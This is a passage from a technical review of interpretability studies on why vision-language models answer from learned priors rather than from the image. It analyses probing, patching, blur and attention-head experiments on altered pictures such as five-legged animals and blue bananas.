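| Animals | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | 2.26 | 93.45 |
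| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives 50%. Without them, average accuracy falls to 11.4%.

The extra legs are easy to see. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model whose counting function marks the location of each object, scored 74.36%. The pictures therefore contain the answer, but these results don't show that the five larger models' visual tokens contain it too.

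GPT-5 later reached 30.72% on the benchmark, helped by 84.72% on chess pieces, though it scored only 4.76% on animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar pattern on its own set of altered images. On counting questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer for 15.1% of the altered images and the usual answer for 84.5%. Its accuracy on the original images was 93.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 13.0% on counting but 74.4% on whether something was present, so the effect depends strongly on the type of question.

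### How much of the bias comes from language?

Some of these errors cannot come from a language prior. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have learned what a particular cell should contain. Yet 43% of answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. Either the surrounding cells influenced the answer, or the visual tokens for the odd cell were too similar to those of its neighbours to tell apart.

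The evidence that learned associations matter is stronger for familiar subjects. When Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question, for example "Nike shoe" instead of "shoe", the average accuracy of two models fell by 4.75 percentage points, even though the pictures were the same. Larger open models also gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones (67.94% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 52.56% for the 7B version). Telling models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.87 points.

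Removing the background had a much larger effect. It cut the share of usual answers from 75.70% to 35.12% and raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. Accuracy therefore rose only about half as much as the share of usual answers fell. The prior may have hidden an inability to count these details rather than overridden a correct count.

Vo and colleagues argue that a lack of image detail does not cause the errors, because tripling image width from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%. Resizing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, but the encoder may still discard the extra leg from a sharp picture. Small size probably does matter for some subjects, since accuracy was 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which usually fill much less of the picture.

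### A probe that tells five legs from four

To test the encoder, Vo and colleagues made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. They trained linear probes on the states of a LLaVA-OneVision model whose language model has half a billion parameters. For comparison, they repeated the test with pictures of four or five rectangles, which have no familiar count. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50.

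| Source of the answer | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe of the connector's output | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe of the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model itself | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

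However, the probe may have detected signs of image editing, which could be easier than counting legs. An image generator made the animals and then edited them to add a leg. If the edit left traces in the texture, a probe could use those traces to separate the two groups. The rectangles avoid this problem, but they have no usual count for the model to default to.

The model can also fail without a prior. On the rectangles, it scored 34 points below the encoder probe, compared with 46 points below on legs. This resembles the Go-board study, in which a model failed to report counts that a probe could recover. Vo and colleagues weakened the prior by cropping the animals to show only the lower half. The share of "four" answers for five-legged animals fell to 78.30%, but the model's accuracy also fell, to 41.95%.

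Vo and colleagues also looked at attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Given an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, the model attended strongly to all five in its last layer but still answered "4". As with other attention maps, this does not show what the tokens at those locations encode. They also describe taking the attention weights from the answer token, which the model processes only after it has chosen that answer.

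### The layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow"

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten models using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the answer position and compared the score of the image's answer ("blue") with that of the language prior's answer ("yellow"). The crossover layer is the first layer where the image's answer takes a lead that lasts into the next layer.

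On average, the crossover came 36% of the way through the language model in DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through in Qwen2-VL-7B. An early crossover did not guarantee that the image's answer would be ahead at the last layer. InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at similar depths, 66% and 60%, but the image's answer finished ahead for 58% of pictures in InternVL2 and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision.

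Larger models in two of the three families followed the image more often. InternVL2 did so 58% of the time at 8B and 87% at 26B, and Qwen2-VL did so 75% of the time at 7B and 96% at 72B. Vo and colleagues found the opposite for counting. Colour may be easier to encode than an extra leg, so that a larger model's better use of the image outweighs its stronger prior for colour but not for counting.

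The researchers then asked whether the models encoded the colour less strongly when they failed. They ran each model on the altered picture and on an ordinary one, such as a yellow banana, and measured

encoding strength = |h(altered) − h(ordinary)|

where h is the model's internal state before the crossover. They divided the average strength in successes by the average in failures. The ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models, and in six of them the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that failures come from how models weigh the two answers, a process they call arbitration, and not from weak perception.

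### What equal encoding strength leaves open

This distance shows that the model encodes some difference between the pictures, but not that it encodes the colour. Suppose one dimension of the state represents blueness and another represents how artificial a picture looks. A change of 3 in either gives a distance of 3, but only a change in the first could support the answer "blue". Editing a photograph to make a banana blue might change both.

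Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also trained linear probes, which reached an AUC above 0.86 only a tenth of the way through every model they probed. Probe confidence was about the same on successes and failures. This is stronger evidence than the distance, but they acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether the model encodes the attribute itself or something correlated with it.

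Another problem is that they counted a picture as a failure if "yellow" outscored "blue" at the last layer, rather than checking the model's actual answer. InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of the 493 pictures (43%) by this measure. But when they scored its actual answers on 293 of the pictures in a later experiment, only 16.4% were wrong. At that rate it would have answered about 81 of the 493 wrongly, so at least 131 of the 212 "failures" were probably correct answers. One possible reason is that the model often begins its answer with a word like "The", so the scores of the colour words at that point do not determine the answer. It is therefore unsurprising that InternVL2's encoding strength was similar in the two groups.

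The researchers also compared seven models and found that encoding strength barely correlated with success (0.198), while the gap between the two answers' scores at the last layer correlated strongly (0.847). Neither correlation is much evidence about what causes the errors. The researchers defined success as a positive gap, so the strong correlation mostly relates the gap's size to how often it is positive. The weak correlation measures encoding strength by raw distance, which typically ranges from 3.80 in one model to 178.60 in another. Much of that variation may reflect the scale of each model's states rather than how well it encodes colour.

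Finally, they tried to correct the errors by steering, which meant adding the average difference between the states for altered and ordinary pictures to every position at one layer. They also tried a more selective version that changed 100 learned features. With the best settings, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was in InternVL2, where steering corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

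Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, it gained 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 near the crossover. The researchers suggest that early states are easier to change. But early steering may work by strengthening a weak encoding, which would fit the resolution account better. All the test pictures had unusual colours, so steering might simply have made the usual answer less likely, as the edit in Liao and colleagues' grey-image test did. Testing the same steering on pictures of ordinary yellow bananas would show whether this happened.

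### When the true count reaches the output

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of original and altered pictures from VLMBias. The model counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the altered versions. For 131 of the 138 originals it counted correctly, it gave the same answer for the altered version.

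The researchers trained a probe at every layer to read a count from 1 to 9 at the answer position. The training data were about 20,000 ordinary photographs on which the model had counted correctly, so the probes could not have learned to recognise traces of editing. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the usual count, the probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than half of the probability to the true count, but probes at later layers assigned more to the usual count.

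This is better evidence that the model encoded the count than a probe trained on the altered pictures would provide. But because the probes are tested at many layers, an occasional error could favour the true count by chance. A useful check would be to measure how often the probes favour "three" at one or more layers when a bird has its normal two legs.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether changes in the probes' readings predicted changes in the output. For each pair, they calculated

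u = probe margin for the altered picture − probe margin for the original

M = output margin for the altered picture − output margin for the original

Both margins, u and M, are the score of the true count in the altered picture minus the score of the usual count. At each layer, a fitted line predicts M from u, allowing for differences between subjects such as animals and flags. An increase of one standard deviation in u was associated with an increase in M of only 0.12 in layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. The same late increase appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA-1.6 model.

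A strong relationship in the last layers is partly inevitable, because the model computes its output from the last state. The weak relationship in the middle layers may mean that the model doesn't use the count encoded there, or that the probes read it too inaccurately to predict anything.

To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers used activation patching in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. While the model processed the original picture, they replaced its state at the answer position with the state from its run on the altered picture. The table shows how far this moved the output margin towards the altered picture's count.

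| Where the researchers replaced the state | Average change in margin |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After layer 27's attention step | 0.227 |
| After all of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

The state after the last layer determines the output, so the change there must equal the whole difference between the two runs. More than half of that difference came from the attention step of layer 27. Only attention moves information between positions, so the answer position received most of the useful evidence from earlier tokens at this step. Probes could read the count at the answer position in earlier layers, but that count had little effect on the answer, much as in Zhang's squiggle task.

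The total effect was small. A change of 0.301 in log-odds multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by about 1.35 (e^0.301). If the usual count leads by 3 in log-odds, it still leads by 2.7 after the change. The change may be larger in some pairs, but the average suggests that the prior usually wins because the altered detail gives the right answer little support, not because the prior narrowly outweighs strong visual evidence. The experiment does not show whether the support is small because the visual tokens hold little evidence or because attention copies little of it.

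A training experiment suggests that the visual tokens contained information the model did not use. Fine-tuning the language model on VLMBias pairs, without training the encoder, raised accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. However, the model may have memorised some of the unusual answers, since its training pictures came from the same benchmark. Replacing only the original model's middle layers with fine-tuned ones raised accuracy to 24.3%, so the late layers account for much of the gain.

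### What the two kinds of patching can show

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used patching, but got a seemingly contradictory result. They inserted states from the run on the ordinary picture into the run on the altered one, at a layer near the crossover. Replacing the states at all positions switched the output from the answer matching the altered picture to the usual answer in 60–84% of cases, while replacing only the last token's state did so in at most 1%. They concluded that last-token patching, a standard method for text-only models, does not work for vision-language models.

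Researchers can learn little about the cause of errors from the large effect of replacing every state. Replacing all the states after layer 18 gives the later layers exactly what they would have received for a yellow banana, so the first word of the answer must be the one the model gives for a yellow banana. The same would happen at any layer, whether the original tokens encoded the colour well or badly. The replacement amounts to swapping the picture, which both the resolution account and the readout account predict will change the answer.

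Patching the image tokens alone changed 51% to 84% of outputs, while patching the text tokens alone changed at most 2%, so the later layers were still taking the colour from the image tokens at that depth. The text tokens may also have held the colour, but the model could have ignored or overwritten it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens changed 57% of outputs and patching all the tokens changed 82%, so the text tokens did matter once the image tokens had changed.

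Last-token patching had little effect partly because it was done at too early a layer. In the examples shown, the researchers patched LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 12 of 32, InternVL2-8B at layer 19 of 32 and Qwen2-VL-7B at layer 18 of 28. Later layers could still copy "blue" from the image tokens and overwrite the inserted state. Zhou and colleagues also found almost no effect in the middle layers, but the effect became large at layer 27 of 36, after the evidence had reached the answer position.

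The two studies also used different measures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted changed answers, while Zhou and colleagues measured changes in the margin, which can move without changing the answer. Counting changed answers would have shown almost no effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, even at the last layer, because patching there produces the model's answer to the altered picture, which was right for only 6 of the 197 pairs. Conversely, in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment, replacing the last token's state at the final layer would have changed the first word as often as replacing every state. The results are therefore compatible, and last-token patching works in vision-language models if applied late enough.

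Nooralahzadeh and colleagues pushed correct answers towards the prior, and Zhou and colleagues started from the original pictures, so neither study used patching to correct a wrong answer about an altered picture. The experiments show where visual evidence passes through the model and when it affects the output, but not which change would have let it override the prior.

### Answers that survive heavy blurring

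Zhou and colleagues also tested how much models' answers on twelve ordinary benchmarks depend on visual detail. They blurred each picture in seven steps until the outlines of objects disappeared, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed independently each time would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching its original answer at all seven steps.

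| Model | Answers unchanged throughout (%) | Fall in accuracy at the strongest blur (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.1 | 12.4 |

On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% when detail was removed. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues argue that models get credit on benchmarks for many answers that do not depend on the removed detail.

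A model that answers "no" by default whenever it cannot detect the object could produce the same numbers. Under heavy blur, it would answer "no" to every question, so only its original "no" answers would stay unchanged. On a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of objects present and absent, these would be about half of all answers, and they could easily be as accurate as the original answers overall. The model might still have used the sharp picture to reach them. The one-in-128 calculation does not rule this out, because a model with a default does not make a new guess at each step.

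The test therefore better measures how often an answer matches the model's default than whether the model used the image. Without any image, the three models still gave their original answer 44% to 47% of the time.

Wrong answers that stay the same when the picture is blurred are more relevant to the readout account. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, said that cows were eating hay when the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat. The prior probably contributed to the error, but blurring cannot show whether the visual tokens from the sharp picture distinguished grain from hay.

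### Separating the prior from poor vision

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, added a control that VLMBias lacks. They used 27 classic illusions, including one in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered version, the two circles really are unequal. The control keeps the two unequal circles but removes the surrounding ones, so the picture no longer resembles the illusion. If a model misses the difference there too, memory of the illusion cannot be the only reason.

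Each model had to say whether the targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. It received credit only if it answered both correctly, so random guessing would give 25%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 |
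| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17 | 17.83 | 91.72 | 23.83 |

GPT-5 detected the difference in about half of the altered controls but almost never in the altered illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did badly on both. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides vision in GPT-5, that the two compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and that Qwen models have more basic visual limits.

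This comparison is a good reason not to assign one cause to all models, but it does not cleanly isolate the effect of memory. Removing the surrounding shapes also removes clutter, and in earlier experiments removing clutter improved accuracy even when no prior was involved. Qwen's low score on the altered controls could come from coarse visual tokens, a failure to compare well-encoded shapes, or a habit of answering "same".

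Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 63.97 points on altered size illusions but fell by 84.30 points on the originals. They take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 could see the difference once it stopped relying on memory. But a model that could see the sizes clearly should have recognised both equal and unequal circles. GPT-5 may have switched from nearly always answering "same" to mostly answering "different". Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about 6 points on both the original and the altered illusions, which a change in its default answer alone would not produce.

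## How do image clarity and prior strength together decide the answer?

If a surprising detail often moves a model towards the right answer but not far enough, a clearer picture or a weaker prior should correct some answers. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested image clarity and prior strength on eleven open models and found that both matter. Together, though, they explain only a small part of why a model answers from the image on one picture and from its prior on another.

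### A rule with two terms

Most of their results are for WHOOPS, a collection of 500 implausible scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. The model completes a sentence about the scene. For each model, the researchers kept only the pictures where it favored the usual answer ("parrot") without the image, which left 391 to 425 pictures. When given the sharp picture, the models favored the answer shown in the image in 64% to 82% of these cases. They follow the image far more often here than on VLMBias, perhaps because telling an eagle from a parrot is easier than counting an extra leg.

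The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted a rule for each model:

log-odds that the image's answer wins = a · log τ − b · π + c

The clarity of the picture is τ = 1 / (1 + σ²), where σ is the blur radius in pixels, so a sharp picture has τ = 1 and log τ = 0. The prior strength, π, is how much more log-probability the model gives the usual answer than the image's answer when it has no image, measured relative to the average picture. Each extra unit of π makes the usual answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the image's answer. The constants a and b weight clarity and prior strength, and c sets the overall rate.

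For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. The model chooses the image's answer over the usual one on 73.4% of sharp pictures, a log-odds of 1.01. A blur of 8 pixels gives τ = 1/65 and log τ = −4.17, so the log-odds fall by 0.31 × 4.17 = 1.29, to −0.28, which is a rate of 43%. A stronger prior would have the same effect on a sharp picture if π rose by 1.29 / 0.22 ≈ 5.9, which would multiply the prior odds of the usual answer over the image's answer by about 360.

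The table compares this calculation with the win rates that Vankadaru and DuTell measured.

| Blur radius (pixels) | Win rate from the rule (%) | Measured win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 (starting point) | 73.4 |
| 1 | 69 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 63 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 57 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 43 | 35.7 |

Light blur did less harm than the rule implies, and strong blur did more. This looks more like a threshold than a steady decline. Codes in Vohra and Xu's eye exam similarly became unreadable below a certain size. A version of the rule with a separate term for each level of blur fit LLaVA-1.5 slightly better.

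Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3-12B, the estimated prior weight was positive but not reliably different from zero. The two effects also added up roughly as the formula assumes. In the models tested with blur at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

### Blur that the model never receives

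Blurring a picture affects the model's answer only if the blur is still there after the model resizes the picture. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, so an 8-pixel blur on a photograph 2,000 pixels wide becomes a blur of about 1.3 pixels, and the model receives nearly the same image as it would without the blur. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures by 8 pixels, the model's win rate fell only to 67.9%, and the fitted clarity weight was 0.06. When they blurred the pictures after shrinking them, the win rate was 35.7% and the weight was 0.31. Blurring only the original files could therefore lead researchers to conclude wrongly that clarity does not matter.

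Proprietary models also depend on clarity. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed the image on 90% to 95% of the pictures when they were sharp and on 76% to 91% when they were strongly blurred. The evidence about their priors is weaker. Their interfaces did not provide a usable measure of the prior, so the researchers used the average prior of the open models instead. With this substitute, only GPT-6.1 Sol had a prior weight reliably above zero.

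### Changing the prior on the same picture

Pictures with strong priors may differ from other pictures in many ways, so a correlation across pictures does not show that the prior causes the errors. Vankadaru and DuTell therefore kept the picture the same and changed the prior by adding a sentence before the one the model had to complete. The added sentence either stated the usual answer ("Normally, …") or called the image unusual.

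Stating the usual answer in the prompt cut LLaVA-1.5's win rate from 73% to 16%. The rule predicted a fall of only 22 points from the measured change in the prior. Calling the image unusual raised the rate by about 3 points, less than the predicted 9. So the prior does influence the answer, but stating the usual answer in the prompt has an additional effect. Lyu and colleagues' false sentences may have worked in a similar way.

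### What the two terms leave unexplained

On pictures held out from the fitting, the two terms explained 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how badly predicted probabilities miss the outcomes. Predicting the same average probability for every picture would explain 0%. The two terms had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.71 for distinguishing pictures where the answer followed the image from those where it didn't, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

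Much of what is missing probably concerns the individual picture. The formula gives every picture the same clarity at a given blur, whether the surprising object is a large eagle or a thin ring. It has no term for how well the visual tokens encode a sharp object, or for how much of that encoding reaches the answer. The resolution and readout accounts disagree about these two quantities, so we cannot use the fitted weights to decide between them. The weights do show that either a loss of visual detail or a strong prior can make the model answer the same question wrongly.

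Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, obtained much better predictions for a different conflict, in which a written passage contradicts the image. For example, the passage describes a grey sky and the photograph shows a blue one. They measured what each source contributed to each question by giving the model one source at a time. Their rule is

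s = β(T) · e(T) + β(V) · e(V) + π₀

where s is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's. The term π₀ is the same quantity when the model has only the question. The evidence from the passage, e(T), is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds from π₀, and e(V) is how far the image alone moves them. The weights β(T) and β(V) are constants for each model and dataset. A perfectly calibrated observer with two independent sources would have weights of 1, and the "bias" in the title is the departure from that.

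The researchers used 2,765 questions and four models. They fitted the weights on cases with only the passage or only the image degraded, then predicted cases with both degraded. The rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in s. A rival rule in which the model follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other explained almost no additional variation, which supports a simple sum. Weights fitted with blurred images and scrambled passages also worked for images with blacked-out areas and passages with less relevant wording.

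This separates the strength of the evidence from the weight the model gives it. On undamaged inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, partly because it states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B gave the passage only 56% to 68% of the weight it gave the image, yet it still favoured the passage on photographs of real-world scenes. A model that follows text may therefore not be discounting the image.

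The measure does not directly apply when the image conflicts with the model's own knowledge, a case Barua and colleagues leave to future work. The image is then the only source, so measuring its effect on the answer means observing the outcome the rule is supposed to predict. An independent measure of the visual evidence would have to come from inside the model, for example from a probe of the visual tokens.

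### Editing the object that contradicts the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell next asked which part of the image supports the vision-language model's answer. They used a segmentation model to outline the contradicting object, such as the eagle, and edited it separately from the rest of the image. The object typically covered 10% to 11% of the image.

Blurring the object alone lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. Greying the object lowered the margin more than greying everything else in ten of the eleven models, although everything else covers about nine times the area. Greying a patch of the same size elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13. The image's influence therefore comes mainly from the object, at least for these pictures. In three LLaVA models tested on ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions, the object did not have more influence than the rest of the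 image.

To test the effect of object size, the researchers cut the object out, rescaled it and pasted it back over a blurred background. Halving its width and height lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08 in the four models they tested. Enlarging its width and height to 1.5 times the original did not raise the margin in any of the three LLaVA models they tested. Pasting the object back at its original size made no difference, so the cutting and pasting did not cause the fall.

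In pictures with the strongest blur, restoring only the object's sharp pixels raised the win rate by 10 to 35 points in the nine models tested. LLaVA-1.5 went from 37.7% to 72.9%, close to its 78.1% on fully sharp versions of the same pictures. Restoring an equal area elsewhere added only 5.5 points.

Sharpening or adding contrast to an object that was already sharp did not help. Across nine models, six levels of these edits changed the win rate by between −4.5 and +0.8 points, and none of the gains was reliable. Neither edit adds information about the object, so this result alone is weak evidence of how the encoder might respond to a better view.

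### Why cropping helps with small text but not here

Cropping the image to the object also did not help overall. It lowered the win rate in eight of the nine open models, by 2.1 to 13.4 points, and left Fuyu-8B's almost unchanged. But on TextVQA, cropping raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on small text by 30.6 points.

The size of the target explains much of the difference. Small text in TextVQA covers less than 0.5% of the image, or under three of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens. An object that covers 10% of the image gets about 58. Cropping can give the text many more tokens, but the eagle already had enough for most purposes. This suggests that coarse visual tokens cause many errors on small text, but not most of the cases in which the model answers from its prior even though the object is large and sharp.

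The two experiments also differ in their inputs, though. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the crop together with the full image, while Vankadaru and DuTell replaced the image with the crop. A crop of an eagle no longer shows that it is sitting on a pirate's shoulder, which may make the sentence harder to connect to the picture. Enlarging the object within the scene avoids this problem, so the lack of any gain from that edit is better evidence that more tokens would not have helped. But the researchers tried it only on LLaVA models.

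The crop's average effect also combines changes in both directions. Before the crop, LLaVA-1.5 followed the image on 281 pictures and the prior on 80. The crop turned 10.8% of the first group (about 30) into errors and corrected 17.7% of the second (about 14), a net loss of 16 correct answers out of 361, or 4.5 points. Across the nine models, the crop corrected 12.5% to 29.2% of the cases where the model had followed the prior. A crop of the same size elsewhere corrected 2.3% to 15.9%.

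The corrected cases were mostly close ones. Before the crop, the usual answer's typical lead was 0.50 to 1.75 in these cases, compared with 1.82 to 4.19 in all the cases that the prior had won. Some overrides are therefore mixed cases, in which the visual evidence was slightly too weak until the crop gave a better view of the object.

Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that a correction will probably have to act inside the model, because evidence about the object already reaches the answer when the picture is clear. Their edits support this for the kinds of preprocessing they tried, but do not show that the encoder captures everything relevant in a sharp picture. If an encoder represented eagles and parrots too similarly, adding contrast would not help, but a better encoder might still correct the error.

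### Where the evidence reaches the answer position

Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to follow the evidence through the network. They ran the model on a colour picture and replaced some of the model's states, either at the visual tokens or at the answer position, with those from a grey version of the same picture. They then measured how much of the grey picture's effect on the margin each replacement reproduced.

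In LLaVA-1.5, replacing the visual tokens reproduced 92% of the effect at layer 12 but only 7% at layer 27. Replacing the state at the answer position reproduced 2% at layer 12 and 88% at layer 27. The two percentages must cross at some point, because the first layers determine everything after them and the last state at the answer position determines the output, but the location of the crossing is informative. It was between 53% and 74% of the way through the language model in all eleven models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was near the late end, at 73%, which agrees well with Zhou and colleagues' finding that much of the evidence for altered counts reached the answer position at layer 27 of 36 in a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model.

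The crossing came at about the same depth when the usual answer agreed with the picture as when it didn't. The researchers also found no reliable difference between conflicts where the model answered from the image and those where it answered from the prior. Visual evidence can therefore reach the answer position by its normal route without determining the answer.

This applies only to pictures where removing the colour moved the margin by at least 0.5, about half of those the researchers tested in LLaVA-1.5. For the others, the colour may have been irrelevant, or its evidence may never have had much effect.

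### Heads that carry one answer or the other

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that deliver the evidence in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. They used GPT-4o to write unfinished sentences for the WHOOPS pictures, such as "The wolf is howling at the" for a wolf howling at the sun. They then applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token and selected the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer ("sun") and the 20 that most favoured the usual one ("moon"). Most of these heads were in the late layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the image's answer put 61% of their attention on the image, compared with 29% for those favouring the usual answer.

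The researchers then weakened the image heads' attention to the image and strengthened the prior heads' attention to the text, which raised the share of usual answers in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%. Applying the same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. The selected heads therefore influence which answer the model gives, although more than half of the usual answers remained even after the change that favoured the image.

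Ortu and colleagues also concluded that the image heads are specific to conflicts. Suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, the object-presence benchmark. But accuracy can stay the same while the margin between the right and wrong answers shrinks, and POPE's yes-or-no questions may rely on other heads.

Vankadaru and DuTell tested the claim more directly by measuring the margin when the picture agreed with the prior. They selected the 20 heads in each model by their direct contribution to the image's answer, and replaced each head's output at the answer position with its average. In LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the margin by 0.88 on conflicts and by 0.65 on pictures that agreed with the prior. In Idefics2, the effect was slightly larger without a conflict. The heads therefore appear to be part of how the models ordinarily use image information.

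In seven of the eight architectures, removing the selected heads switched the answer from the image to the prior in 4% to 25% of the conflicts where the model had originally followed the image. Removing random heads from the same layers changed at most 6.5%. In the eighth architecture, Gemma-3, the selection method picked mostly early heads that had little effect. A method based on each head's estimated effect found later heads that mattered in two of the three sizes tested.

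When the researchers strengthened these heads by tripling the difference between each head's output and its average, 12% to 33% of the WHOOPS answers that had followed the prior switched to the image's answer. In those cases, evidence for the image's answer had reached the answer position, or had been available for these heads to copy there, but had too little effect, which fits the readout account. On ViLP, another set of unusual pictures, the same change made 3% to 12% of the correct, image-based answers wrong, and in four of the nine models it corrected no more errors than strengthening random heads could.

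The overridden pictures may also provide these heads with less visual evidence. In LLaVA-1.5, removing the heads lowered the margin by about 0.3 on the pictures where the model's answer followed the prior, compared with 0.88 on all conflicts. Some difference is inevitable, because the answer is more likely to follow the image when the visual evidence is strong. But the difference means that in many of the errors, either the visual tokens held less evidence or the heads extracted less of it, rather than strong visual evidence reaching the output and being outweighed by an even stronger prior.

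### Heads that respond to the word "usually"

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied the opposite error. They gave five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models did well on the first question. On the second, where the right answer for the strawberry is red, accuracy was 17.7% to 55.7%, because the models often reported the colour in the picture.

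For pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly, the researchers patched states between the two runs. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had strong effects. Removing those that promoted the correct answer to each question changed 68% to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They concluded that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

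That conclusion does not explain why a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs when the question is about the picture, not about what is usual. The method also compared two questions about one picture, so it would naturally select heads that respond to the word "usually". When Lietzow and colleagues instead kept the question the same and changed the picture, they found heads whose removal changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The paper acknowledges that the imbalance depends partly on how researchers choose the heads.

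Attention maps would show this switch in some models but not others. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads moved about a fifth of their attention away from the image when the question asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the heads' attention to the image barely changed, but they copied different information.

### When the visual pathway supports the wrong answer

The image itself can also push the model towards the wrong answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models about objects that were absent but often appear in similar scenes. The models wrongly answered "yes" 12.6% to 15.9% of the time.

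For each question, the researchers replaced the visual tokens with very noisy versions, then restored one attention or MLP component at a time to its state from the clean run. They measured each component's effect by how much restoring it changed the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They called components with larger effects on correct answers a grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on errors a hallucination pathway. Each model had 26 to 48 such components in total.

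Restoring a component of the grounding pathway usually favoured the right answer when the models were right and the wrong answer when they were wrong. This reversal occurred in all five models. It seems to contradict the idea that good visual evidence reaches the output and a prior overrides it, since the visual pathway was supporting the error. For example, a photograph of a laid table might produce visual tokens that suggest a fork even if there is none.

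However, part of the reversal follows from the method. On a question the model got wrong, the clean run favours the wrong answer by definition. If the noisy run favours it less, restoring any component that carries the image's influence will tend to move the score back towards that answer. The result shows that the image contributed to these errors, but not whether the encoder misrepresented the object or the language model drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate representation.

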